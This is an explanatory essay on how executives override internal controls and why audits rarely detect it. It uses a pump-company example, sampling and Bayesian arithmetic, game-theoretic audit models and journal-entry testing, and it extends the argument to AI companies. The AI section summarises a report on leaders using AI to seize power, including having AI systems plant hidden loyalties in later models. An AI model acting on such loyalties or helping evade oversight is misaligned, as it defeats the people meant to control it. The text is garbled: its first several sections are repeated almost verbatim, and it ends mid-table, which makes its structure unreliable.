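# Management override of internal controls, why audits rarely catch it, and what this means for AI companies

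## What management override is

Management override of internal controls happens when the executives responsible for a company's controls bypass them, or order others to, for an improper purpose. An internal control is any rule, process or technical barrier that a company uses to prevent or detect errors and misconduct, such as a password on the payroll system or a second signature on a cheque. Most thinking about override comes from financial auditing, where the usual purpose is to make results look better than they were. Auditing standards treat override as a fraud risk in every audit.

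Management override can also occur outside accounting. COSO, a joint body of professional groups that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, defines it as overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes, either for personal gain or to make an organisation's performance or compliance look better. An executive who secretly bypasses a safety rule for personal advantage fits that definition even if every figure in the accounts is right. Override is therefore relevant to AI companies, whose leaders help set the rules on who may use their most powerful models.

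### A payment that needs two approvals

Suppose a pump manufacturer requires two approvals for any supplier payment above $10,000, one from the manager who ordered the goods and one from the finance department. A clerk may enter the payment in the accounts and release the money only when both have signed the form. The finance chief tells the clerk to process a $400,000 payment to a consultancy without the signatures, and the clerk does.

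The rule was decent. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* gives two reasons for splitting a task between people. Two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. Controls of this sort are preventive. Detective controls find problems afterwards, and the standard example is reconciling the company's cash records with the bank's. A reconciliation would not help the pump company, because its books and the bank's records both show $400,000 going out.

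An auditor who arrives in January can do a test of controls, in which he checks whether the rule was well designed and whether people followed it. He might draw 40 of the year's 6,000 large payments and look for two signatures on each form. If the November payment is the only bad one, his chance of drawing it is 40 in 6,000, or about 0.7%. He may miss the override even when he draws that payment, if the finance chief has since told two people to sign the form.

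He can also carry out a substantive procedure, which tests the recorded item itself, whatever the controls over it. He picks out the $400,000, perhaps because it is large or because someone posted it at nine in the evening, then reads the contract and asks the consultancy what it did for the money. The signatures hardly matter here because he is checking whether the company bought anything.

The company may also want a written opinion on its payment rule, for instance to show a lender. In an attestation, the company states a claim, such as "every supplier payment above $10,000 this year had two approvals before release", and an independent practitioner examines the evidence and writes a conclusion on whether the claim meets stated criteria. Much depends on how the company words the claim. Firms that run payroll or similar services for other companies can already commission two types of report,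 as the Center for Audit Quality explains. A type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls, while a type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. The November payment would not change a type 1 conclusion about the pump company, because it did not affect the design of the rule.

An audit offers at most reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a practitioner doesn't promise certainty either. Accountants also use "reasonable assurance" for what the controls themselves provide, which US securities law defines as the level that would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. Controls fall short of certainty partly because people make mistakes and controls cost money. The Center for Audit Quality also lists fraud, collusion and management override, any of which can stop even a well-designed control from working.

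### Failures, exceptions and changes of rule

A large payment without two signatures does not by itself prove override. The clerk might have missed a blank space on the form, or the rule might be flawed, for example because it lets one person sign in both places. In either case the control has failed, but possibly without anyone intending it to.

Suppose instead that the factory floods, and a supplier wants $400,000 before it will send generators. The company's rules let the finance chief release an emergency payment alone, provided she records the reason and tells the audit committee (the board members who oversee financial reporting and the auditor) within a week. COSO calls this kind of authorised exception management intervention, and considers some provision for it necessary because nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk. Executives who intervene generally do so openly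 and under a policy, whereas those who override a control usually leave no document and mean to cover up what they did.

The board might also decide that $10,000 is too low a threshold and raise it to $500,000 from 1 November. After that, a $400,000 payment with one signature breaks no rule. An auditor may well report that the control is now too weak, but this is not override, because the board was entitled to change the rule and did so openly.

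Override is hardest to distinguish from a change of rule. If the finance chief may set the threshold, she can raise it on Monday, make the payment on Tuesday and lower the threshold on Wednesday, and the records will show that she had authority for every step. COSO defines override by its purpose, so this would still be override if she did it to push an improper payment through. But auditors see less of purpose than of anything else. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, acknowledges that management's intent is difficult to determine. So before anyone can say what would count as bypassing a rule, they need to know who may change it and who is told about the change.

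### Why rank matters

A warehouse worker who wanted to send $400,000 to a friend would have to get around the payment rule. The finance chief has easier ways to do it, partly because she may have written the rule. The US securities regulator's rules define internal control over financial reporting as a process "designed by, or under the supervision of" the company's principal executive and financial officers, so a finance chief is likely to know where the controls are weak. Morrow, in an article on fraud prevention, imagines an audit committee chair who cannot understand how the company overstated its revenue when management and the auditors had both signed off the controls as effective. This can happen because the people who design controls can also bypass them.

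She also has authority over the people who apply the rule. The clerk knew about the two signatures and posted the payment anyway, because the finance chief sets the clerk's pay and can fire the clerk. The PCAOB notes that management can direct employees to commit fraud or ask them to help with it. According to the accountancy notice *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, the finance chief and the controller, who runs the accounting department, generally plan invented accounting entries and involve junior accounting staff.

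Almost all the evidence the auditor examines in January, including forms, system reports and explanations, reaches him through people who answer to the finance chief. If she told three employees what to say about the consultancy, their matching accounts are weak corroboration. Forged or backdated approvals are also hard to detect, since auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so.

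The ability to override controls doesn't depend only on formal rank. In *Management Override* (2026), a short piece of advice for public bodies, the Minnesota State Auditor says that people who can override controls include those with a strong personality and those with "too many important things to do" to follow procedure. A founder whose staff revere him could presumably do so too, whatever his job title.

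An executive's good character does not rule out override. In *Management Override of Internal Control* (2016), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants advises audit committees to set aside their beliefs about management's integrity, because override is mostly the work of "good executives gone bad" rather than of consistently dishonest people. That claim would be hard to verify, but the advice is sound as long as honest people under pressure can persuade themselves that override is justified. The PCAOB gives the example of managers who regard a misstatement as temporary and expect to correct it when results improve.

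### The same problem with a model in place of money

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power over a country. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. The report argues that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking could remove that check for whoever controls them. As models grow more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer people use them without safeguards. But according to the report, such limits would probably not bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and employees would find this hard to prevent. Once AI systems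 can do the research themselves, the company also loses a practical reason to give its human researchers access. A leader with exclusive access might then have AI systems build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, and governments or armed forces might deploy those models without knowing.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI developers to have security that holds against a company's most senior executives as well as against outsiders. Anyone using a model without guardrails (the training and monitoring that keep it from helping with harmful requests) should have to go through an interface that logs and monitors what they do, or get permission from several people. They think it would be better still not to train such models at all. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. The company should store a digital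 fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that later tampering can be detected. A designated team should try to break through these defenses under realistic conditions. Davidson and colleagues also call for independent auditors with deep access, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of what the models can do and who uses them for what. They want the strongest capabilities shared with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself.

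This argument concerns AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want such power. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to gaining it. Its response is that some safeguards, such as government oversight, are not the leader's to remove, and that a leader has more to lose by removing a measure that the company has established, justified well and made easy to work with. I find no numbers behind either point, and the second seems weaker, because the finance chief at the pump company also faced an established rule that was easy to follow.

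## What management override is

Management override of internal controls happens when the executives responsible for a company's controls bypass them, or order others to, for an improper purpose. An internal control is any rule, process or technical barrier that a company uses to prevent or detect errors and misconduct, such as a password on the payroll system or a second signature on a cheque. Most thinking about override comes from financial auditing, where the usual purpose is to make results look better than they were. Auditing standards treat override as a fraud risk in every audit.

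Override can also happen outside accounting. COSO, a joint body of professional groups that publishes a framework for internal control, defines it as overruling prescribed policies or procedures for illegitimate purposes, either for personal gain or to make an organisation's performance or compliance look better. An executive who secretly bypasses a safety rule for personal advantage fits that definition even if every figure in the accounts is right. This makes override relevant to AI companies, whose leaders help set the rules on who may use their most powerful models.

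### A payment that needs two approvals

At an invented company that makes pumps, any payment to a supplier above $10,000 needs two approvals, one from the manager who ordered the goods and one from the finance department. A clerk may enter the payment in the accounts and release the money only when both have signed the form. The finance chief tells the clerk to pay a consultancy $400,000 without the signatures, and the clerk does it.

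The rule was decent. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* gives two reasons for splitting a task between people. Two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave, and they are less likely to both make the same mistake. Splitting a task is a preventive control. Detective controls find problems afterwards, and a common example is reconciling the company's cash records with the bank's. A reconciliation would not help the pump company, because its books and the bank's records both show $400,000 going out.

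In January an auditor can run a test of controls to check whether the rule was well designed and whether people followed it. He might draw 40 of the year's 6,000 large payments and look for two signatures on each form. If the November payment is the only bad one, he has about a 0.7% chance of drawing it. Even if he does, he may miss the override if the finance chief has since told two people to sign the form.

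The auditor can also carry out a substantive procedure, which tests the recorded item itself, whatever the controls over it. He might pick out the $400,000 because it is large or because someone posted it at nine in the evening, then read the contract and ask the consultancy what it did for the money. The signatures hardly matter here, because he is checking whether the company bought anything.

The company may also want a written opinion on its payment rule, for example to show a lender. In an attestation, the company states a claim, such as "every supplier payment above $10,000 this year had two approvals before release", and an independent practitioner examines the evidence and writes a conclusion on whether the claim meets stated criteria. The wording of the claim matters a good deal. The Center for Audit Quality explains that firms that run payroll or similar services for other companies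 can already commission two types of report. A type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls, while a type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. The November payment would not change a type 1 conclusion, since the rule on paper was as sound after the payment as before.

An audit offers at most reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Accountants use the same phrase for what internal controls provide, and in that context US securities law defines it as the level that would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. Assurance falls short of certainty partly because people make mistakes and controls cost money. The Center for Audit Quality also lists fraud, collusion and management override, any of which can stop even a well-designed control from working.

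### Failures, exceptions and changes of rule

A large payment without two signatures does not by itself prove override. The clerk might have missed a blank space on the form, or the rule might be badly designed, for example by letting one person sign in both places. Controls can fail in these ways without anyone intending it.

Suppose a company's factory floods, and a supplier wants $400,000 before it will send generators. The company's rules let the finance chief release an emergency payment alone, provided that she records the reason and tells the audit committee (the board members who oversee financial reporting and the auditor) within a week. COSO calls this kind of authorised exception "management intervention" and considers some provision for it necessary, because nobody can design a process that anticipates every risk. Executives generally intervene openly and under a policy, but when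 they override a control, they usually don't document it and intend to cover up what they did.

The board might also decide that $10,000 is too low a threshold and raise it to $500,000 from 1 November. A $400,000 payment without the two signatures would then break no rule. The new threshold may be foolish, and an auditor may well report that the control is now too weak, but the change is not override, because the board was entitled to make it and did so openly.

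The hardest distinction to draw is between override and a change of rule. If the finance chief may set the threshold, she can raise it on Monday, pay on Tuesday and lower it on Wednesday, and the file will show valid authority for every step. COSO's definition depends on purpose, so this would still be override if she did it to push an improper payment through. But purpose is the hardest thing for an auditor to see. *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, acknowledges that management's intent is difficult to determine. So before anyone can say what it would mean to bypass a rule, they need to know who may change it and who is told about the change.

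### Why rank matters

A warehouse worker who wanted to send $400,000 to a friend would have to defeat the payment rule. The finance chief has easier ways, partly because she may have written the rule. The US securities regulator's definition of internal control over financial reporting, which the Center for Audit Quality reprints, describes a process "designed by, or under the supervision of" the company's principal executive and financial officers. A finance chief is therefore likely to know where the controls are weak. Because the people who design controls can also bypass them, a company can overstate its revenue even when management and the auditors have both signed off the controls as effective. Morrow, in an article on fraud prevention, imagines an audit committee chair who cannot understand how this happened at his company.

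The finance chief also has authority over the employees who apply the rule. The clerk knew about the two-signature rule but posted the payment anyway, because the finance chief sets the clerk's pay and can fire the clerk. The PCAOB notes that management can direct employees to commit a fraud or ask for their help with it. According to the accountancy notice *Guidance issued on management override of internal controls*, the finance chief and the controller, who runs the accounting department, generally plan invented accounting entries and involve junior accounting staff.

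Almost everything the auditor looks at in January, including the forms, system reports and explanations, reaches him through people who answer to the finance chief. If she told three employees what to say about the consultancy, their matching accounts provide little corroboration. Forged approvals also have a fair chance of passing, because audits rarely involve authenticating documents, as the PCAOB accepts.

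The power to override controls doesn't come only from formal rank. *Management Override* (2026), the Minnesota State Auditor's short piece of advice for public bodies, says the people who can override controls include anyone with a strong personality and anyone with "too many important things to do" to follow procedure. A founder whose staff revere him would presumably qualify, whatever his job title.

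An executive's good character does not rule out override either. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, in *Management Override of Internal Control* (2016), advises audit committees to set aside their beliefs about management's integrity because, it says, override is mostly the work of "good executives gone bad" rather than of consistently dishonest people. That claim would be hard to verify, but the advice does not really depend on it, because honest people under pressure can rationalize a misstatement. They may, for example, regard it as temporary and expect to correct it when results improve.

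### The same problem with a model in place of money

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize power over a country. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. The report argues that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking could remove that check for whoever controls them. As models grow more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer people use them without safeguards. But Davidson et al. doubt that such limits would bind a chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and they think employees would find this hard to prevent. Once AI systems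 can do the research, the company also loses a practical reason to give its human researchers this access. A leader with exclusive access might then have AI systems build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, and governments or armed forces might deploy those models unaware of the loyalties.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds against a company's most senior executives as well as against outsiders. People who use a model without guardrails (the training and monitoring that keep it from helping with harmful requests) should have to go through an interface that logs and monitors what they do, or get permission from several people. A company could also avoid training such models at all. Different teams should control different stages of development, and several people should review all the code. The company should store a digital fingerprint of each finished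 model in several safe places so that it can detect later tampering. A designated team should try to defeat these safeguards under realistic conditions. Davidson and colleagues also call for independent auditors with deep access, protection for whistleblowers, and disclosure of what the models can do and who uses them for what. The strongest capabilities should be shared with several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself.

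All of this concerns AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would want such power. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way. It replies that a leader has no authority to remove some safeguards, such as government oversight, and has more to lose by removing a measure that the company has established, justified well and made easy to work with. The second argument seems weaker, because the finance chief at the pump company also faced an established rule that was easy to follow, and overrode it with one instruction to a clerk.

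A model-access restriction is a control on who inside an AI company may use, change or copy a model, and for what purpose. The company might enforce it with multi-party authorisation, a technical rule that an action proceeds only when two or more named people approve it. A chief executive who tells an engineer to switch off the rule and grant the access is doing much the same thing as the finance chief did in November.

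### Four claims about leaders

Suppose an AI company announces that its leaders cannot bypass the restrictions on its models, and hires a practitioner to attest to this. The announcement could mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence.

1. A restriction exists, and it operated during a stated period. For this the practitioner needs the written rule, the system settings and a sample of access requests with their approvals, which is an ordinary test of controls. The pump company could have obtained such a conclusion for the year of the $400,000 payment, from a practitioner who did nothing wrong.

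2. Stated procedures found no override. This is a report of a search, so its worth depends on what the practitioner looked for and on whether the records were complete. An access that nobody logged will not turn up in the log. The claim can be true while an override lies undiscovered.

3. No leader can override the restriction alone. Here the subject is what leaders are able to do, and a clean year proves little about that. The practitioner would have to trace every route to the model, including the rights to change permissions, alter logs or rewrite the rule, and show that each route needs a second person. There is a catch in the word "alone". The finance chief never touched the keyboard; she gave an order. If giving an order counts as acting alone, and it probably should, then the second person must be someone whom the leader cannot dismiss or lean on, and the evidence has to cover reporting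 lines and employment terms as well as software.

4. The leaders cannot override the restriction even together. Splitting a task between insiders cannot support this claim, because that method relies on collusion being unlikely, and the claim is about what happens when the insiders do collude. Some necessary step would have to lie with an outsider, such as another organisation that holds one of the keys. The practitioner would need to show that the leaders have no way round the outsider, and also that they cannot lawfully end the arrangement next month.

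## Why testing controls cannot rule out override

An ordinary test of controls can support a claim that a restriction existed and operated during the year. The bodies that write auditing standards warn against concluding from a year of clean tests that no executive bypassed the restriction, and simple arithmetic shows that such tests are usually weak evidence for that conclusion.

### The reasoning in the standards

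The PCAOB explains in its fraud standard that managers who falsify the accounts often do it by overriding controls that otherwise appear to work. The pump company's two-signature rule, for example, would appear to work in almost any sample. The PCAOB adds that override happens in unpredictable ways, so an auditor cannot draw up a complete list of methods to check for.

People who commit fraud make the evidence unreliable by withholding documents, lying in answer to questions and altering records. The PCAOB's examples include faked electronic approvals on payment authorisations. Tests of controls examine these approvals, but auditors rarely authenticate them. A secret side agreement with a customer can change the meaning of a genuine contract without altering the document. People who collude can give the auditor false evidence that the controls have been working, and a complicit supplier or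 customer can send a false confirmation. An auditor can therefore do everything properly, find the evidence persuasive and still be wrong. The PCAOB also warns that procedures effective against error may be ineffective against fraud.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries outside the United States use, takes much the same position. Its latest revision, dated July 2025, appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) and applies to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB says auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by other employees, because managers can override the controls that stop other employees from committing similar fraud. Detection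 also depends on how skilful the culprits are, how often they act, how large each amount is, how far they collude and how senior they are. Most of these factors make it hard to catch an executive who overrides a control once or twice a year with help from subordinates.

Auditors who find that a company's controls work can normally do less testing of the recorded items themselves. But the IAASB requires them to carry out certain procedures against management override in every audit, even if the controls test well and they think the risk at that company is low. Because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways, auditors must always treat override as a fraud risk to the financial statements as a whole.

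Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, an auditor need not carry out procedures designed to find forged documents. But he must investigate if he comes across warning signs such as a serial number out of sequence, an unfamiliar font or a file last edited after its supposed completion date. He might then ask the other party to the document directly, bring in an expert or run software that checks authenticity. These steps will catch careless forgers, but they do little to detect a finance chief who persuades two colleagues to sign a real form after the event.

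The IAASB says that the limits of an audit do not justify settling for less than persuasive evidence. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors not to settle for it, and to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. Otherwise, an auditor who missed a fraud could always plead that nobody would have found it, since any document may be forged and any witness coached. I see no conflict between this requirement and admitting the limits. An auditor who has only a clean control test does not yet have persuasive evidence about override and has to look for it elsewhere.

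### How likely a sample is to include an override

Suppose the pump company has grown, and 10,000 payments a year now need two approvals. The finance chief has overridden the rule three times, and the records of all three payments show it. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this section unless a source is named for them.) The auditor draws 60 payments at random. Each override has a 0.6% chance of being among them, so the chance that he draws at least one is

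1 − (1 − 0.006)³ ≈ 1.8%.

With a sample of 25, the chance is about 0.7%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the three, he would need to check roughly 6,300 payments.

A sample of 60 is still sensible for the job auditors usually give it, which is finding careless mistakes. If clerks forgot the second signature on 5% of payments, a sample of 60 would include at least one bad form about 95% of the time. Careless mistakes tend to recur, so a modest sample will usually catch those frequent enough to matter. But an executive may need to break the rule only once, for a payment large enough to change the year's results, and the sample can miss that payment. This is one reason a procedure that works against error can fail against fraud.

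If forged or late signatures fool the auditor half the time, the chance of finding an override in a sample of 60 drops from 1.8% to 0.9%.

Now suppose the three overrides left no record among the 10,000 approvals. The chance of drawing one is then zero, even if the auditor tests all 10,000. Auditors use "completeness of the population" to mean whether the records they select from include every relevant item. A population can be incomplete in many ways, and a larger sample fixes none of them. The finance chief could have the money sent through a different system, or book it as something that needs no approval. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text lists several techniques of this kind, including altering the reports that would highlight improper activity, changing the logic of a computer application, and exploiting weak control over its event logs. It also mentions shared logins, which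 leave a record of the action but not of who took it, so a larger sample would not identify the person either.

### What a clean result is worth

The auditor finds no override in his 60 payments. How much should that reassure him? Bayes' rule gives the answer once he has stated how likely he thought override was beforehand, and how likely a clean sample would be with and without it:

P(override | clean) = P(override) × P(clean | override) ÷ [P(override) × P(clean | override) + P(no override) × P(clean | no override)]

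Say he began with a 5% probability that the finance chief had overridden the rule three times, and otherwise not at all. If she had not, a clean sample is certain. If she had, it is still 98.2% likely. This gives

0.05 × 0.982 ÷ (0.05 × 0.982 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 4.9%.

The auditor's estimate of the probability of override has fallen from 5% to 4.9%. The starting figure is the most arbitrary number in the calculation, but the result does not depend much on it. A clean sample multiplies the odds of override by 0.982 whatever they were, so an auditor who began at 50% would end at about 49.5%. If the finance chief overrode the rule three times every year, the auditor would need 39 years of clean samples to halve the odds.

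Clerks make mistakes even in honest companies, so a clean sample is never certain. These mistakes should be about as common whether or not the finance chief has overridden the rule, so they would make clean samples rarer in both cases and leave the ratio of the two probabilities almost unchanged.

The table shows the effect of larger samples. The last column assumes that half of the executives who override the rule leave no record of it in the population.

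| Payments checked, of 10,000 | Chance of drawing an override, if all three are recorded | Probability of override after a clean result, if all are recorded | The same, if half of overriders leave no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 1.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 6,300 | 95% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |

Checking every recorded payment removes the auditor's doubt only if the records are complete. If some are missing, it reduces the doubt from 5% to 2.6%, and almost all of that reduction comes from the first 6,300 payments. After those, he would do better to investigate whether records are missing.

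### Managers who anticipate the audit

The calculation so far leaves out how the finance chief responds to the prospect of an audit. She knows that an auditor is coming and may know roughly what he will test. Economists model this as a game in which the manager chooses whether to cheat and the auditor chooses how hard to look, each taking the other's likely choice into account. *Internal controls and the detection of management fraud* (Caplan, 1999), an early paper on the subject, deals with internal controls and the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

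Smith, Tiras and Vichitlekarn (2000), in *The Interaction between Internal Control Assessment and Substantive Testing in Audits*, modelled an audit in two stages. The auditor first examines the controls to assess the possibility of fraud, then runs substantive tests on the items themselves. In their model, the probability of undetected fraud was the same however the auditor divided her effort between the two stages, though spending some of it on controls could save her money.

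*Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process*, a recent working paper by Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger (2025), shows where this odd result comes from. It builds on the model of Smith and colleagues and starts from an equivalent case. A company has either strong or weak controls, and only the manager knows which. He decides whether to commit fraud, which brings him a benefit F if it goes undetected and a penalty P if it is found. Under strong controls, fraud also carries a cost x for getting round them. The auditor chooses her effort, a, at a cost of c per unit, and finds an existing fraud with probability 1 − e^(−ba), where b measures how productive her effort is. If she misses a fraud, she loses D, for example through damage to her reputation. She never accuses an honest manager.

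Neither player can settle on a simple plan. If the manager never cheated, the auditor would stop looking, and if she stopped looking he would cheat. In equilibrium she works just hard enough that a manager with weak controls gains nothing on average from fraud, which means that a fraud escapes with probability P ÷ (F + P). The additional cost x is then enough to keep a manager with strong controls honest. The auditor, for her part, works until one more unit of effort costs her as much as it saves. That condition fixes the overall probability that a fraud occurs and escapes her at

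c ÷ (bD).

The rate of undetected fraud, c ÷ (bD), does not depend on the manager's benefit or penalty. Suppose this rate is 1%, the benefit of fraud is $1 million and the penalty is $3 million. Fraud then occurs with a probability of about 1.3%, and three-quarters of it goes undetected. If the benefit doubles to $2 million, the probability of fraud rises to about 1.7%, but the auditor works harder and only 60% goes undetected, so the rate of undetected fraud stays at 1%.

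Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger then give the auditor free software that looks for anomalies in the company's data and classifies its controls as strong or weak, with some errors. Managers commit less fraud as a result, but the auditor also does less work, so a fraud that does occur is more likely to escape detection. These two effects cancel exactly, so in this model information about controls does not reduce the amount of fraud that gets past the audit. As before, this is because the auditor stops, after either classification, when another unit of effort is no longer worthwhile for her.

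I would not take the exact cancellation too literally, because it depends on a detection formula in which the value of extra effort shrinks in proportion to the chance that a fraud would still escape. Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger also call their paper preliminary. The general mechanism seems more robust. An auditor who hears good news about the controls has a reason to reduce her effort, and the manager can foresee that she will.

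The cost x matters most for override. In the model, strong controls are informative because they raise the manager's cost of committing fraud. This cost is large for the warehouse worker at the pump company, but for the finance chief it may be only the effort of one conversation with a clerk. As x approaches zero, fraud becomes about as worthwhile under strong controls as under weak ones, so knowing how strong the controls are does little to help the auditor judge whether the manager has cheated.

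Another result is that when the auditor can tune the software towards spotting weak controls or confirming strong ones, the setting that is best for her does not always minimise fraud. The same could presumably happen with any control test that the tester designs herself, because she pays for the work but bears only part of the loss from a missed fraud.

These models cover a single audit, but companies have audits every year, and the record of earlier ones affects what the next auditor expects. Patterson, Smith and Tiras, in *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, study two years in a row. They place their work in a line of models that includes one by Newman, Patterson and Smith from 2001, and two-stage models by Patterson and Smith in which tests of controls inform later substantive tests. Here the effort in both years goes directly into finding fraud. The manager is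 dishonest with a known probability θ, and a dishonest manager chooses how much fraud to commit. The auditor chooses an effort x (not the cost x of the previous model) and finds the fraud with probability 1 − e^(−x). If she finds it in the first year, the game ends. If she does not, the probability that the manager is dishonest becomes

θe^(−x) ÷ (θe^(−x) + 1 − θ).

This is the same calculation as for the sample of 60, with e^(−x) in place of 98.2%. A clean year is evidence against fraud in proportion to x, the effort spent looking for it. For the sample of approvals, x was 0.018.

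For comparison, suppose θ is again 5% and the model's costs and penalties are set so that the first year's auditor finds half of any fraud. A clean first year is now good reason to lower the probability that the manager is dishonest from 5% to about 2.6%. Suppose a new auditor with the same costs takes over for the second year. She is less suspicious, so she works less and finds only about 39% of any fraud. A dishonest manager expects this and commits around 60% more fraud than in the first year.

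Patterson and colleagues find that an auditor who stays for both years works harder in the first, because discovering a dishonest manager early saves her trouble later. She works less in the second year than a new auditor would, but the probability of undetected fraud is lower in both years than it would be with a change of auditor.

That comparison assumes that the auditor reports what she finds. Patterson and colleagues describe a 2010 model by Corona and Randhawa in which an auditor who missed a fraud one year and notices it the next may keep quiet, because reporting it would expose her earlier failure. The model includes no penalty for hiding the fraud, so it probably exaggerates the temptation. But a reader who sees only the auditor's report should allow for this possibility, because it is another way a company can receive a clean report despite override.

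These results are all theoretical, so they can't provide a percentage for a real company. They still give a reason for caution that sampling arithmetic leaves out. Enlarging a control test changes what the manager does, and she may move the fraud to a place the test does not cover.

### How far the argument reaches

Control tests can still give auditors some evidence about executives, though auditors learn more from a bad result than from a good one. In the United States, auditors of many public companies must report material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in the controls over financial reporting. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sarbanes Oxley* describes a study that found a significant association between such weaknesses and fraud that later came to light. The association came entirely from weaknesses that gave people a general opportunity to commit fraud, rather than from narrower problems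 such as a mistake in one kind of calculation. In McCombs School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud* (2017), Donelson, who worked on the study, calls a reported weakness a red flag for fraud by the chief executive, but he also says that "even though you double the rate, the overall risk is still low."

The study could count only frauds that were discovered, and weak controls may make a fraud easier to discover as well as easier to commit. Still, its results suggest that good controls deter some executives, perhaps because getting round them requires help from more people, each of whom might refuse or talk. This is evidence against the extreme version of the argument, in which executives can get round any control so easily that its quality doesn't affect what they do.

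Control tests also give better evidence of what people could do than of what they did. If an auditor finds that the finance chief can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money under her own login, he knows she could do all three, whether or not she ever has. If he finds that she lacks those rights, he has ruled out only that way of overriding controls.

Auditors can avoid the sampling problem by testing every payment. A computer can compare all 10,000 payments with the approval rule as easily as it can compare 60, and according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, automated tools make it easier for auditors to evaluate large amounts of data. If the records are complete and genuine, a full check shows whether anyone broke the rule. The harder questions are whether the finance chief could have kept a payment out of the records, faked an approval or changed the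 rule for a day. To answer them, the auditor needs evidence other than the approvals, such as bank statements that reach him without passing through the finance chief's department.

The argument is weaker for procedures that look for override directly. Suppose an auditor examines unusual payments, asks the recipients what they supplied, and would uncover an override 60% of the time if there were one. A clean result would then lower his estimate of the chance of override from 5% to about 2.1%, whereas a clean sample of approvals would lower it only to 4.9%. Recipients can lie too, and a consultancy that took $400,000 for nothing has a strong reason to. But the finance chief would now need the cooperation of someone outside the company, over whom she lacks the authority she has over the clerk.

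## The procedures auditors must perform against override

The PCAOB and the IAASB require auditors to look for override in every audit by examining journal entries, reviewing management's estimates for bias, and finding out why the company entered into any large and unusual transactions. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text then requires the auditor to decide whether the company calls for further procedures.

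A journal entry is a record that changes balances in a company's accounts. At the pump company, software creates most of them, for example when a customer receives an invoice. A few people can also type entries by hand to correct a mistake or make a year-end adjustment. A manual entry is one of the easiest ways for an executive to improve the profit figure, since no goods or money have to move and no customer has to cooperate.

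### A year-end entry, step by step

Suppose the pump company's executives earn a bonus if annual profit reaches $20 million. When the accounts department closes the books, profit is $17.6 million. On 4 January the finance chief logs in and posts an entry dated 31 December. It moves $3,000,000 out of the year's costs and into "deferred installation costs", an asset account that nobody has used for four years. Companies may properly record some spending on future work as an asset and charge it against profit later. The entry, which she describes only as "reclass", raises profit to $20.6 million.

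The auditor first learns how entries get into the accounts. The PCAOB expects him to find out who can start an entry, what approvals it needs and what evidence it leaves, because some systems record entries without a paper record. He also looks at the controls over entries, such as templates with preset account numbers or a report that lists entries outside the usual limits. At the pump company he finds that the controller approves the clerks' manual entries but nobody approves the finance chief's. She could therefore have made an improper entry without help, though he has no evidence yet that she did.

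The auditor must also ask the people who prepare the accounts whether they have seen anything inappropriate or unusual. An assistant might mention that profit rose by $3 million over the holiday, or she might keep quiet because the finance chief decides her pay. But someone who wouldn't volunteer a suspicion may be reluctant to lie when asked directly, and two people may give inconsistent answers. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text requires the auditor to investigate such inconsistencies.

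Before the auditor picks entries to test, he needs evidence that he has all of them. A common method is to take each account's opening balance, add every entry in the file, and compare the result with the closing balance. If the finance chief had deleted her $3 million entry from the file, the remaining entries might add up to costs of $84.2 million while the accounts showed $81.2 million. The auditor can also extract the data from the company's system himself instead of accepting a file from her department. He has to compare the ledger, the main record of the accounts, with the published figures too, because executives can make some adjustments directly in the draft financial statements, for instance when they combine the figures of several subsidiaries.

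A complete file may still contain false figures. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text warns that managers can change the amounts a system posts automatically, sometimes with little or no visible trace, and the balances would still agree. In a group of companies, auditors need evidence of completeness only for the parts where they perform further procedures, according to the IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) on the latest revision. An executive who knows which subsidiaries fall outside those procedures could post a false entry in one of them.

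A random sample would probably miss the finance chief's entry, so the auditor searches for features that false entries tend to share. This entry has most of the features on the PCAOB's list, though the finance chief could have avoided each of them.

| Feature of many false entries | The finance chief's entry | How she could have avoided it |
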